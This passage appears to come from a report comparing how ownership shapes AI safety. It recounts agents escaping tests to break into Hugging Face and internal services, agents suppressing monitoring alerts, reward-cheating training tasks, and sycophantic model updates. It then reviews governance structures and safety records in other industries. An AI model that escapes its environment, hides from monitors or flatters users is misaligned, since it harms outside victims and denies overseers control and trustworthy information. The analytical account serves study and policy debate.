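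The tests made the agents' misbehavior worse. ExploitGym had 898 puzzles, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved, and 93% of the puzzles that agents discussed on their message board during the attack were among those 198. At UK AISI, mistakes in the instructions sometimes led an agent to believe that the challenge had no legitimate solution. Better tests would not have prevented all the misbehavior, because some of UK AISI's agents misbehaved even when they had everything they needed to solve the challenge properly.

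Other causes were decisions. OpenAI already used software to monitor its agents' reasoning in much of its other work, but did not run it on these tests. A monitor that only watches doesn't change what the model can do, so including one would not have made the results less accurate. Leaving the filters off is defensible, because a test with them on measures the filters as well as the model. OpenAI says that the monitoring it had in place by late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. By then it had improved its monitors with hindsight, so the July version might have done less well.

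OpenAI also had warnings. In late May one of its teams saw an agent using an earlier message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June an alarm led staff to another ExploitGym run, and on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July the company discovered that agents had taken over an internal service, and shut that service down. Testing resumed on 7 July, and the agents escaped again the next day.

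These events may reflect a company in a hurry, or a large organisation whose teams did not talk to each other. OpenAI says that the leaders handling the July problem did not understand what the agents' messages meant, which supports the second explanation, and a government ministry could make the same mistake. Internal messages about why testing resumed after two days would help to decide between these explanations, and the California lawsuit may make some of them public.

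Outside investigators could not settle this. Three people wrote the independent report, two from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, and one from Redwood Research. They took no payment from OpenAI, but they spent only six days on its premises and looked mostly at events from 7 to 13 July. Their remit excluded the earlier incidents in training and OpenAI's own investigation. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report, although they say they noted any important removal. They could therefore explain in detail why the agents attacked, but not why managers had missed the signs. The Decoder reports that METR has since called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents.

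In July, Anthropic thought its incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models. A month later, having learned more, it blamed both in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The models had been willing to do harm to complete a narrow task, and had explained away evidence that their targets were real.

That second account also contains the best evidence that a developer's pace can affect how its agents behave. By the spring of 2026, Anthropic was producing practice tasks for training faster than it could check them for flaws that reward cheating. In April it froze changes to the tasks for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of them. To test the effect of such flaws, it trained a model on 80 faulty sets of tasks. In simulations, the model broke out of its test environment and attacked outside systems, while the models Anthropic sells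 did not behave as badly. The experiment exaggerates the effect, because real training contains a much smaller share of faulty tasks. Anthropic says only that the remaining flaws may have contributed to its incidents. If hurried training does make agents more reckless, an owner has more influence over this hazard than over prompt injection, which has no known fix.

### What the same failure under different owners shows

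Two public benefit corporations, a listed company controlled by its founder and a subsidiary of another listed company all had agents enter real systems without permission. That this happened under such different forms of ownership is some evidence for the engineering thesis. The evidence is weaker than four independent cases would be, because Anthropic and Meta used the same contractor, whose mistake may account for both of their incidents. All four developers also compete to sell agents, so rivalry could explain the shared failure, as it could with the AI browsers. Osmonbekov (2026) reported in *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI* that Meta admitted its incident one day after launching Muse Code to compete with OpenAI and Anthropic.

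UK AISI is a more useful comparison because it has no shareholders and sells nothing. It still gave agents open internet access, did not monitor the test as it ran, and admits that it was too slow to reconsider these arrangements as models became more capable. An organisation can therefore make this kind of mistake without a profit motive. UK AISI noticed the problem within three days and stopped the runs within an hour of the alert, but the alert came from a general security alarm, so luck may have played a part.

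The comparison is limited because UK AISI was testing models that companies had trained. It shows that a public tester can be careless, but not whether a public developer would have produced a less reckless model. The results do suggest that training matters. GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved in one of its 35 runs (3%), and Mythos 5 in nine of its 43 (21%). Some later agents reused accounts left by an earlier one, so the runs were not independent and the gap may be misleading. Anthropic's models had been the hardest to hijack in tests of prompt injection, so resisting an outsider's instructions is evidently a different skill from staying within the limits of a task. The two developers have the same legal form, so that can't explain the gap in misbehavior either.

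On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, calling the attack "the predictable result of an internal culture" that puts growth before safety, according to AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026). OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. Each side is relying on the thesis that helps its case. The defendants include the OpenAI Foundation, which controls the company. That control evidently did not prevent the attack, though nobody can say whether the company would have been more careless without it.

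One of California's allegations concerns OpenAI's choices. After the attack, OpenAI said that for the most severe alerts, staff should pause an agent's activity unless they could show within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. The complaint alleges that an agent got out during training on 20 September, and that OpenAI detected it within minutes but the run continued for two more hours before a human reviewer stepped in (IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*). No court has tested this allegation. If it is true, and the alert was one of the most severe, OpenAI broke a rule it had announced less than a month earlier. The company's later decisions to pause training and cancel a release are better evidence of what it will give up for safety.

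### Why incident counts cannot rank owners

Incident counts are hard to compare across owners because they depend heavily on what people decide to include. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that OpenAI had made 27 losses of control public but admitted to more than 80 when investigators asked. According to Reuters' *OpenAI alerts more than 100 groups about rogue AI agent activity*, the company had notified more than 100 organisations about its agents' activity. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents.

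The largest figure includes many incidents from tests that try to provoke bad behaviour (*OpenAI и Anthropic расследуют уже десятки тысяч инцидентов с поведением ИИ-моделей*, 2026), so it is not a count of attacks. In one such test, Claude Opus 5.5, running without its usual safeguards, tried to leave its test environment or change its settings in 1.5% of runs. Anthropic rated every case as minor. At that rate, 100,000 runs would produce 1,500 incidents without hurting anybody, while a company that ran no such tests would have none of these incidents to report.

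Incident rates per test aren't directly comparable. Agents reached real systems in about one in 23,500 of the runs that Anthropic reviewed, and acted without permission in one in 12 of UK AISI's. UK AISI's rate is about 1,900 times as high, but it comes from a single hard challenge in which agents were deliberately given internet access, and it includes failed attempts. Anthropic's rate covers a wider range of cybersecurity tests and counts only successful break-ins.

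Differences in detection and disclosure distort the figures further. Suppose one developer runs a million tests, an agent escapes in one of every 100,000, and the company detects and publishes 80% of the escapes. It reports eight. A second developer's agents escape ten times as often, but it runs only 100,000 tests, detects a fifth of the escapes and publishes half of those. It reports one, so the first developer looks eight times worse despite being more careful.

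Developers have mostly disclosed incidents voluntarily, and the lawsuit may discourage them from doing so. Bonta cited OpenAI's own report that its agents had suppressed monitoring alerts, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Other developers will have noticed that what a company publishes can become evidence against it. A law requiring every developer to report the same kinds of incidents would reduce the advantage of keeping quiet.

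Such a law would probably not reach the developers outsiders know least about. UK AISI, whose job is to reveal what models can do, published its incident within a week, but a military laboratory could classify the same kind of event. The victim might not be able to identify the developer. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face caught the intruders and reported them to the police without knowing whose agents they were. If they had belonged to an intelligence agency, Hugging Face might still not know, and the public would have no record of an incident at the agency.

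## How AI companies are governed and what they decided

A company can delay a profitable AI model only if someone has the authority to order the delay and enough support to sustain it. In an ordinary company, that person answers to investors, who lose money during the delay. Anthropic and OpenAI have each adopted an unusual legal structure meant to weaken investors' influence over such decisions. Several decisions since 2023 show how well those structures work under pressure.

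### Who controls Anthropic

Before an American company sells shares to the public, it files an S-1, which describes its finances, its risks and who controls it. Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October. The filing sets out five classes of share, and the class for public investors began trading on 19 November.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
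| A | Public investors, founders and others | One per share, 49.9% in total | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | Almost none | Yes |
| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% on general matters | No |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes four of the seven directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | A few limited matters | No |

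Anthropic has separated the claim on profits from the right to decide, two things that ownership usually combines. Its F and T shares carry most of the power but earn nothing. Amazon and Google have very little say, although each has more than $100 billion at stake.

Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that the founders' share elects the three directors whom the trust doesn't choose. Each founder has one vote on how to use the share. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, therefore needs at least three of the other six founders to agree with him. If there is no majority, the share's votes generally follow those of the Class A holders. Selling new shares doesn't dilute the 50.1%. According to Libnanews' *Anthropic*, the arrangement starts to wind down once there have been fewer than three eligible founders for 90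 days, and 450 days later the company takes the share back without payment.

Each founder also owns about 240 million ordinary shares, worth roughly $20 billion at the offer price. They have pledged to give away 80% of their holdings, which would leave each with about $4 billion. Their financial motive is therefore weaker than most founders' but not negligible.

The trust has five seats for people with no financial interest in the company, and four are filled. Its members are a global health executive, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that they can't dismiss Amodei themselves, but they can replace a majority of the directors, who could. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* says the company doesn't expect the trust to intervene in day-to-day decisions or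 ordinary commercial strategy. The company wants it to concentrate on extreme events, for instance by making sure leaders have an incentive to test future models for catastrophic risks rather than prioritize being first to market above everything else.

Mowshowitz (2026), however, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. Three weeks before the filing, a blogger known as loops reviewed the company's charter in *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026) and found no provision that let other shareholders override the trust. The blogger presumed that a large majority of shareholders could dissolve the trust under the trust agreement, which was not public. The founders' 50.1% was also new. Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026) compares seven drafts of the S-1 and reports that the first had no founder share.

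As Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public, it also gave its existing employees more power. This is a sensible defence if outside investors are the danger, but employees also own shares, and some could sell part of their holdings on the first day of trading. A trustee who wants to hold back a model may face more resistance from employees who expect to get rich than from a pension fund that can't outvote anyone.

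### What Anthropic told its investors

An S-1 must also list what could go wrong. Companies tend to list every risk they can think of, because investors can sue over an omitted one. A warning is therefore weak evidence that the company expects the event, but better evidence of how the company thinks its business works.

Anthropic told investors that its success depends largely on continuing to develop the most advanced models, and that many rivals have far more money, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Mowshowitz notes a stronger claim, that the company will lose to its rivals unless it succeeds in using AI to build better AI. Anthropic also warned that it might delay or abandon opportunities for the sake of its mission, even when this hurts shareholders in the near term. The warning makes it harder for a shareholder to complain later about a delay, but doesn't commit the company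 to one.

Anthropic also warned that a catastrophe involving its models could exceed what any single insurer, and possibly the whole industry, could cover (IT Masters Mag's *IPO de Anthropic*). Compulsory insurance is one remedy for the problem Shavell describes, in which a firm can't pay for the harm it causes, but Anthropic's warning suggests that such insurance may not be available for the worst cases.

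The largest source of commercial pressure on Anthropic in the filings may be its suppliers rather than its shareholders. According to The Tech Portal, the company has committed to spend about $895 billion, nearly all of it on computing, with $69.8 billion due within a year. Revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.96 billion, or about $68 billion a year at that rate. Anthropic also had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments before the share sale, so it could afford to hold back a model for some months. A pause of several years would be harder to afford, and no voting structure can change what the company owes. A public laboratory with the same contracts would owe the same amount, though it might be able to ask taxpayers for help.

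### OpenAI's foundation and Meta's founder

The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit, appoints all the directors of the OpenAI business and can replace them. Its safety and security committee can also stop a release. When this structure took effect in October 2025, Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, published the conditions on which she had agreed not to oppose it. Under those conditions, the company's directors must consider only its mission on safety and security questions, not the shareholders' financial interests. This is stricter than the ordinary duty of a public benefit corporation, which only has to balance the two.

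However, the foundation is a less independent overseer than Anthropic's trust. Most of its directors also sat on the company's board when the structure took effect, so they were largely supervising themselves. The foundation also owned about a quarter of the company, and its charitable budget grows with the value of that stake, whereas Anthropic's trust gains nothing if Anthropic's share price rises.

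Meta has no trust or foundation above it. Mark Zuckerberg owned about 13% of its shares in 2025 and controlled about 61% of the votes, enough to elect the whole board by himself. Anthropic's seven founders together own a similar share of their company, but they must agree with one another and choose only a minority of the directors.

Zuckerberg's position shows that a founder who is free from shareholder control can use that freedom for any purpose. Meta's virtual-reality division made an operating loss of $17.7 billion in 2024, after years of complaints from investors. A founder with that much power could spend the same amount on safety, or ignore safety altogether. Legal 500 reports that Meta's plan to reorganise its shares and preserve his control is now being challenged in a Delaware court.

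### Who prevailed at OpenAI in 2023 and 2025

On 17 November 2023 the board of OpenAI's non-profit dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The board had full legal control of the business, and the three outside directors who voted to remove him held no shares in it. Within days more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered to hire them. Altman returned less than a week after his dismissal, and three of the four directors who voted against him lost their seats.

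Pressure from staff explains this outcome better than ownership does. The non-profit had the right to decide, but it couldn't run an AI company without researchers. The employees' reasons for threatening to leave are harder to establish. Many admired Altman, and many were also about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, which the crisis put at risk. Microsoft had no seat on the board, but its job offer made the threat believable.

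The evidence that the episode was a fight about safety is weak, although it is often described as one. The law firm WilmerHale later reviewed the dismissal for the new board and concluded that it followed a breakdown in trust, not concerns about product safety or the pace of development. The crisis therefore shows that a united staff can defeat a board without shareholders, but not whether such a board would stop a dangerous product. Anthropic's trust could face the same problem if it ever used its directors to remove Amodei, and Anthropic's employees would have votes as well as the option of resigning.

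In December 2024 OpenAI proposed that the for-profit company should control its own business, leaving the non-profit as a wealthy shareholder. Investors wanted a more conventional company, and SoftBank had the right to cut its investment sharply if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of 2025. In May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, OpenAI announced that the non-profit would stay in control.

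OpenAI's need for capital, which was large because its rivals were raising so much, best explains why it wanted to restructure. The law best explains why it did not get everything it wanted, since a charity's assets must serve its stated purpose and the attorneys general enforce that rule. In this case, the non-profit form mattered mainly because it let public officials influence the restructuring. An ordinary company could have reorganised without their approval.

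### Pausing alone and pausing together

Anthropic's published frontier safety framework sets out what the company does when it finds dangerous capabilities. Until February 2026, the framework included a pledge to pause development if the company's safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic then rewrote it and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

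Competition from rivals best explains this change. The new condition frees Anthropic from its promise when a rival is close behind, as the race model of Armstrong and colleagues would predict. Pressure from the stock market can't explain it, because Anthropic was still nine months away from listing its shares. The trust was already in place, and earlier versions of the framework required the board to consult it about changes, so its members either accepted this one or failed to prevent it. Private investors may also have wanted the change, but a non-profit that distrusted its rivals could have argued for the same condition in good faith.

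OpenAI paused some training on its own in August 2026, after its agents had broken into Hugging Face. For two weeks it stopped the training that prepares its newest models for release, and it held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, as its *Path to Astra* (2026) reports. In September it announced a wider pause covering training, testing and the use of tools by its most capable models. It then shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

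These decisions are evidence against a simple version of the race argument, in which no company can stop unless everyone does. But the pauses were short, and Anthropic had suspended some of its own riskier training at about the same time, so OpenAI probably fell behind less than it would have if its rivals had continued at full speed.

When OpenAI found in early July that agents had taken over an internal service, it resumed testing after two days. The owners, chief executive and technology were much the same in August, but by then the public knew about the break-in and lawsuits were likely. This suggests that reputation and law explain the August pause better than ownership does. However, OpenAI had also learned how serious the problem was, and that alone might have led a manager with no concern for reputation to stop. The shelved release is harder to attribute to publicity, because outsiders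 had not seen the internal tests that revealed the failures.

For any longer slowdown, Anthropic and OpenAI both want everyone to slow down at once. In September, Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination across the industry and cooperation between governments. He committed Anthropic to bringing in evaluators without waiting for others. Altman agreed with the essay and promised that OpenAI would do the same. Mowshowitz reads the S-1 as confirming that Anthropic will not do the rest alone.

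On the day of the listing, though, Amodei promised to pace training and deployment, "taking as long as is necessary to have confidence that they are safe" (Hindustan Times). That sounds unconditional, but the framework makes pausing depend on the company's lead, and the prospectus describes falling behind as a threat to the business. The prospectus is probably the better guide because investors can sue over misleading statements in it, although lawyers also write such documents to emphasize risks.

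Competition again best explains why a company would slow down only if everyone else does. Antitrust law also contributes, because competitors who agree to delay products risk breaking it. The position is also convenient, because it lets a company call for caution for years without giving up any revenue. Zuckerberg instead suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and said Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). If his account is accurate, Meta, the company with the fewest formal checks on its founder, also held back a product.

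### Why models flatter their users

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter people and agree with them. Both the technical cause of this risk and the company's decisions about it are unusually well documented.

The technical cause is how developers turn a raw language model into an assistant. People compare pairs of answers and mark the one they prefer. The developer trains a second model to predict those preferences, then trains the assistant to produce answers that the second model scores highly. If people tend to prefer answers that agree with them, the assistant learns to agree.

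Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta and found sycophancy in all of them. In the preference data they examined, agreement with the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer people chose, and people sometimes preferred a well-written flattering answer to a correct one. At the time, OpenAI was controlled by a non-profit, Anthropic was a public benefit corporation, and Meta was controlled by its founder. The evidence on sycophancy therefore fits well with the view that AI risks come from the engineering alone.

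OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that made ChatGPT more sycophantic. The company released the update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, on 25 April 2025. During training, it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI concluded that this had weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery. The updated model praised bad ideas and encouraged people's anger and impulsive decisions.

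A small example shows how adding a reward can reverse a model's behaviour. Suppose training scores each answer as

(1 − w) × quality + w × approval,

where w is the weight on users' ratings. An honest answer gets 0.8 for quality and 0.5 for approval, and a flattering one gets 0.6 and 0.9. With w at 0.2, the honest answer wins by 0.74 to 0.66. With w at 0.5, the flattering one wins by 0.75 to 0.65. The two are equal when w is one third. These numbers are invented, but in any such system somebody has to choose the weight.

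OpenAI's decision to release the update was a separate mistake. The results of its standard tests looked good, and users who tried the new version in a trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and sided with the users. It later called this the wrong decision. It began withdrawing the update on 28 April, three days after the release.

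Unlike prompt injection, the extra flattery had a quick fix. OpenAI restored the older version of the model and needed no scientific discovery. Much of the additional risk therefore came from choices about what to reward, what to test and which evidence to trust. A company that earns money from frequent use has an obvious reason to trust its users' judgment. But the non-profit controlled OpenAI at the time, and a public broadcaster that judged its chatbot by audience ratings could have made the same mistake.

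Users also add to the pressure. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, many people complained that they missed the older model's warmth, and the company quickly restored GPT-4o for paying customers. Any developer that wants to keep its users will feel some of this pressure, whether or not it makes a profit.

### Safety scores by type of owner

Twelve companies had published frontier safety frameworks by late 2025. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored them against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34% and Cohere, a private Canadian company, came last with 8%. The median was 18%.

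A company that matched the best of the twelve companies on every criterion would score 54%. The gap between that score and the median is widest in risk governance, which covers who makes decisions and who checks them. There, the hypothetical company would score 75%, while the median is 20%. In risk analysis, the figures are 39% and 17%. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies can borrow governance practices from other industries, but that methods for analysing AI risk may not exist yet. If so, the low governance scores mostly reflect unwillingness, as the ownership thesis would predict, and lack of knowledge explains more of the weakness in risk analysis.

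SaferAI, the organisation behind that study, had rated five large developers in July 2025, according to Time's *Top AI Firms Fall Short on Safety, New Studies Find*. In December 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, graded the same companies in its *AI Safety Index*, which covers their wider conduct as well as their frameworks.

| Type of owner in 2025 | Company | SaferAI | AI Safety Index |
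|---|---|---|---|
| Public benefit corporation with a trust | Anthropic | 35% | C+ |
| Company under a non-profit | OpenAI | 33% | C+ |
| Listed, founder-controlled | Meta | 22% | D |
| Part of a listed company | Google DeepMind | 20% | C |
| Private, founder-controlled | xAI | 18% | D |

Anthropic and OpenAI, the two companies with a public-interest body above them, rank highest on both measures. If the order were random, a given pair would take the top two places out of five one time in ten, so this is suggestive at best. The two measures aren't independent, since they draw on many of the same documents. The index also gives some credit for a company's legal structure, so its grades partly reflect the structure they are being compared with. Anthropic and OpenAI also differ from the others in ways unrelated to their owners. People who worried about advanced AI founded both companies, and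 both depend on AI for nearly all their business.

More detailed scores weaken the pattern. Stelling and colleagues scored each company's framework on whether it provides for a senior executive in charge of risk. Anthropic scored 75%. Microsoft, Cohere and G42 each scored 25% despite their different ownership: Microsoft is publicly listed, Cohere is private, and G42 is an Abu Dhabi company with state investors. The other eight companies, including OpenAI, described no such role.

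These scores measure written promises, not behaviour. Less than three months after the study appeared, the company with the highest score withdrew its pledge to pause. Stelling and colleagues had already noted that several companies measure risk relative to their competitors, and warned that this could let standards fall together. Many of the promises are also vague, worded with phrases such as "may consider" even for decisions as important as a pause.

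Law could make the promises firmer. California can now fine large developers up to $1 million for violating their own frameworks. Anthropic took in that much about every eight minutes in the third quarter, so a fine would matter mainly for the publicity. The law may even encourage companies to promise less.

### What companies disclose and whom experts hold responsible

Listed companies face more disclosure rules than private ones, but so far this hasn't made them open about AI risks. In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) searched the public documents of 200 of the world's largest listed companies for mentions of 24 AI risks. They found that 32% of the largest 100 acknowledged none of them, and estimated the figure at 62% for the largest 1,000.

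Of the companies in the sample that develop general-purpose AI, 85% acknowledged discrimination but only 15% acknowledged misalignment, the danger that a system pursues goals its makers did not intend. Almost no company of any kind acknowledged competitive dynamics, meaning a race in which developers neglect safety. A company that doesn't mention a risk may still be managing it. Companies also have an incentive to discuss risks that regulators already ask about.

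The study can't compare types of owner because it covers only companies that were publicly listed in December 2025, when Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX were private. Anthropic warned about catastrophe and competition in its S-1, which suggests that going public can lead a company to make statements that the average listed company doesn't. However, Anthropic had been discussing these dangers for years before anyone required it to.

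Disclosure rules can change how companies behave. Saeri and colleagues cite research finding that after Britain required listed companies to report their greenhouse gas emissions, those companies cut emissions by about 8% relative to European peers, with no change in ownership. Emissions are much easier to measure than the risk of misalignment, so an equivalent rule for AI might achieve less.

The list of risks comes from a companion survey, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), which asked 272 experts to rate the 24 risks over three rounds. Between rounds, the experts saw one another's anonymous reasons and could revise their answers. Dangerous capabilities, a risk from the technology, and competitive dynamics, a risk from the developers' situation, tied for the highest severity rating, at 3.49 on a five-point scale. The experts put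 the chance of a catastrophe within five years, such as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, at 21.5% for dangerous capabilities and 16.6% for competitive dynamics.

The experts also considered a future in which governments and companies adopt practical safety measures. They still put the chance of dangerous capabilities causing a catastrophe above 10%, but no longer put the chance from competitive dynamics that high. They evidently thought competition was easier to control than the capabilities. The researchers warn against treating these estimates, which summarise opinions, as measured frequencies.

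The experts assigned most responsibility for dealing with the risks to the developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies, but considered users and the general public the most vulnerable. This is typical of an externality. The survey defined responsibility by who is able to address a risk, who ought to, and whose failure to act would let the harm happen. A state laboratory that built the same models would meet that definition as fully as Anthropic or Meta.

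## Safety records of different owners in other industries

Nuclear power, nursing homes and manufacturing have long safety records, and in each industry some sites have changed owners while keeping much the same equipment. They are therefore the closest available substitute for giving identical AI systems to different owners. Most of these sales were between private owners, so they are better evidence about investors' incentives than about public ownership.

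### Sold and unsold factories

Private equity firms buy whole companies, usually with a lot of borrowed money, and aim to resell them at a profit within three to seven years. Critics expect these owners to cut spending on maintenance, training and supervision. Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw (2020) tested this in *Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety*, using listed US companies that private equity firms bought between 1997 and 2007.

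Their data come from an annual US government survey. Employers have to log every injury that needs more than first aid, and the government collects these logs from hundreds of thousands of factories, warehouses, shops and other workplaces.

Comparing injury rates before and after a sale would make the new owners look safer than they are, because American injury rates have fallen for 40 years, by about 0.25 injuries per 100 workers each year. Over five years, a typical workplace would improve by more than one injury per 100 workers even without a sale. Comparing sold workplaces with unsold ones after the sale can also mislead, because the sold ones may have been more dangerous to begin with.

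Cohn and colleagues combined the two comparisons, a method that economists call difference-in-differences. They looked at each workplace in the four years before the sale and the four years after it, leaving out the year of the sale. They matched it with up to five workplaces in the same narrow industry that no private equity firm bought during the period. Each match had between half and twice as many employees. With invented numbers for factories, the calculation looks like this:

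| Injuries per 100 workers | Before the sale | After the sale | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sold factories | 6.7 | 4.7 | −2.0 |
| Unsold factories | 6.4 | 5.2 | −1.2 |
| Difference | 0.3 | −0.5 | −0.8 |

The sold factories improved by 2.0 and the unsold ones by 1.2, so only 0.8 of the improvement can be attributed to the sale. The sold factories started out slightly more dangerous, but this doesn't affect the result because the calculation uses only the changes.

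With thousands of observations, Cohn and colleagues do the same sum by fitting an equation:

injury rate = α + φ + β × after + γ × (sold × after) + error.

Here α is a number for each workplace that accounts for its permanent features, such as an awkward old building. φ is a number for each industry in each year that accounts for changes such as a safer machine that the whole industry adopts. "After" is 1 in the years after the sale and 0 before it, and "sold" is 1 for workplaces that changed hands. β measures any remaining change that the sold and unsold workplaces share, so γ is the extra change at the sold ones. In the invented example, γ is −0.8.

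The method assumes that the sold factories would have changed as much as the unsold ones if nobody had bought them. If the sold factories were about to install safer machines anyway and would have improved by 1.8 without the sale, the sale would account for only 0.2 of the improvement. Nobody can observe what would have happened, but researchers can check whether the two groups changed by similar amounts before the sale. Cohn and colleagues found no clear difference in those years. The gap opened in the second year after the buyout, which makes sense if new owners need time to change how people work.

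Injuries fell more at the sold workplaces, by 0.74 to 1.00 per 100 workers, or 11% to 15% of the starting level of 6.7. That range reflects different versions of the equation, and the statistical uncertainty is wider. The 95% range for the lowest estimate is about 0.2 to 1.3, so the study is good evidence that injuries fell but weaker evidence of how much.

Inspections suggest that the drop in injuries was real and not just a result of the new owners recording fewer of them. Before the buyouts, government inspectors found a serious violation at about a third of the workplaces they inspected. Afterwards, that share fell by 7 to 10 percentage points relative to similar workplaces.

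When the owner changed, employment at the average workplace also fell by about 13%. It fell mostly where injuries were already rare, so cutting dangerous jobs probably does not explain the fall in injuries. Executives told the researchers that managers collected much more information about daily operations. Debt rose too, and injuries seem to have fallen less where the buyer borrowed more, though that estimate is imprecise.

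The companies also left the stock market. One executive recalled that buyers sometimes planned for two years of lower earnings, which he thought listed companies could not do. Injuries fell more at companies that many stock analysts had followed. Injuries did not fall after buyouts of companies that were already private, although that sample was small. These results would fit the idea that pressure for quick profits had been hurting workers, but Cohn and colleagues call any such conclusion speculative.

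Fewer injuries did not mean that employees were better off overall. *Private Equity Buyouts and Employee Health* found no evidence in the records of 56,000 Dutch employees that buyouts damaged their health. But employees lost income and jobs, and those in poor health lost far more than the rest.

### Reactors and railways under new owners

About half of US nuclear reactors changed owners after electricity markets opened to competition in the late 1990s. Utilities with government-regulated prices sold them to companies that sell power at market prices. Investors owned both the sellers and the buyers, so this was not privatisation. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety to save money.

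*Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) used the same method as the buyout study, comparing sold reactors with unsold ones. The sold reactors had fewer of the sudden power changes that indicate a malfunction, fewer fires and fewer serious enforcement actions, and their workers received less radiation. Hausman describes the estimates as noisy because such events are rare.

Her explanation is that a shutdown costs the new owners more. A reactor is expensive to build but cheap to run, so nearly everything it earns from an extra hour of operation is profit. If a 1,000-megawatt reactor sells power at $30 per megawatt-hour, a ten-day shutdown costs it about $7 million in sales. A utility could often recover its costs through regulated prices, so it had less reason to avoid outages.

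The output figures support this explanation. Hausman cites Davis and Wolfram's finding that the sold reactors generated over 40 billion extra kilowatt-hours a year, a rise of 10 percentage points. Karney (2019), in *Electricity Market Deregulation and Environmental Regulation*, reproduced the increase with more years of data. Running reactors for longer could have caused more accidents, but evidently not enough to show up in the records.

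The improvement in safety is less certain than the rise in output. Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, corrected what they considered errors in the data and method and found a much smaller effect on emergency shutdowns. They could not distinguish the effect from zero when they left out 2008 and 2009, which makes the result fragile. Hausman (2019) replied to their criticisms in *Comment*. The disagreement is about whether safety improved or stayed the same, and neither side found that the profit motive had made the reactors more dangerous.

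The price rules changed at the same time as the owner, so the study cannot separate their effects. If Hausman's explanation is right, a utility that kept its reactors but had to sell their power at market prices would have had the same reason to prevent shutdowns. The explanation also depends on a regulator that can close an unsafe plant. Hausman warns that safety might have worsened under weaker safety regulation, and that an owner whose plant is about to close for good may not pay for repairs.

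From April 1994 the British government split the state-owned British Rail into about 100 organisations and privatised them. Many people feared that splitting the system would make it less safe, because a company running trains would depend on other companies for track and maintenance.

*Rail safety and rail privatisation in Britain* (Evans, 2007) compares the privatised railway with its own past, because no similar British railway stayed in public hands. Accidents had been declining under British Rail, so Evans projected that decline forward to estimate how many would have happened without privatisation. He covered almost all fatal accidents, and the most important non-fatal train accidents, from 1967 to 2003.

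The privatised railway had fewer accidents of every type than projected. Collisions and derailments killed more people than expected, but only because a single crash, at Ladbroke Grove in 1999, was so severe. Evans found no evidence that privatisation had made the railway less safe.

His method is weaker than a comparison with unsold sites. If the whole network had installed a new safety device in the 1990s, the device's benefit would look like a benefit of privatisation. The projection also assumes that British Rail would have kept improving at the same pace. An International Transport Forum review of railways in several countries, which included a new analysis of Japan's privatisation, found few studies, and none with evidence that restructuring had harmed safety.

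More recent British figures are good but don't show which owner was responsible. Evans (2020), in *Fatal Train Accidents on Britain's Main Line Railways*, reports that 2019 was the twelfth year in a row without a fatal collision, derailment or overrun. For much of that time private companies ran most of the trains, while Network Rail, which has no private shareholders, owned the track. Evans estimated the underlying rate at 0.17 fatal accidents a year, or about one every six years. Even at a constant rate of 0.17, there would have been about a 13% chance of twelve years without one.

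### Nursing homes and the care that families cannot judge

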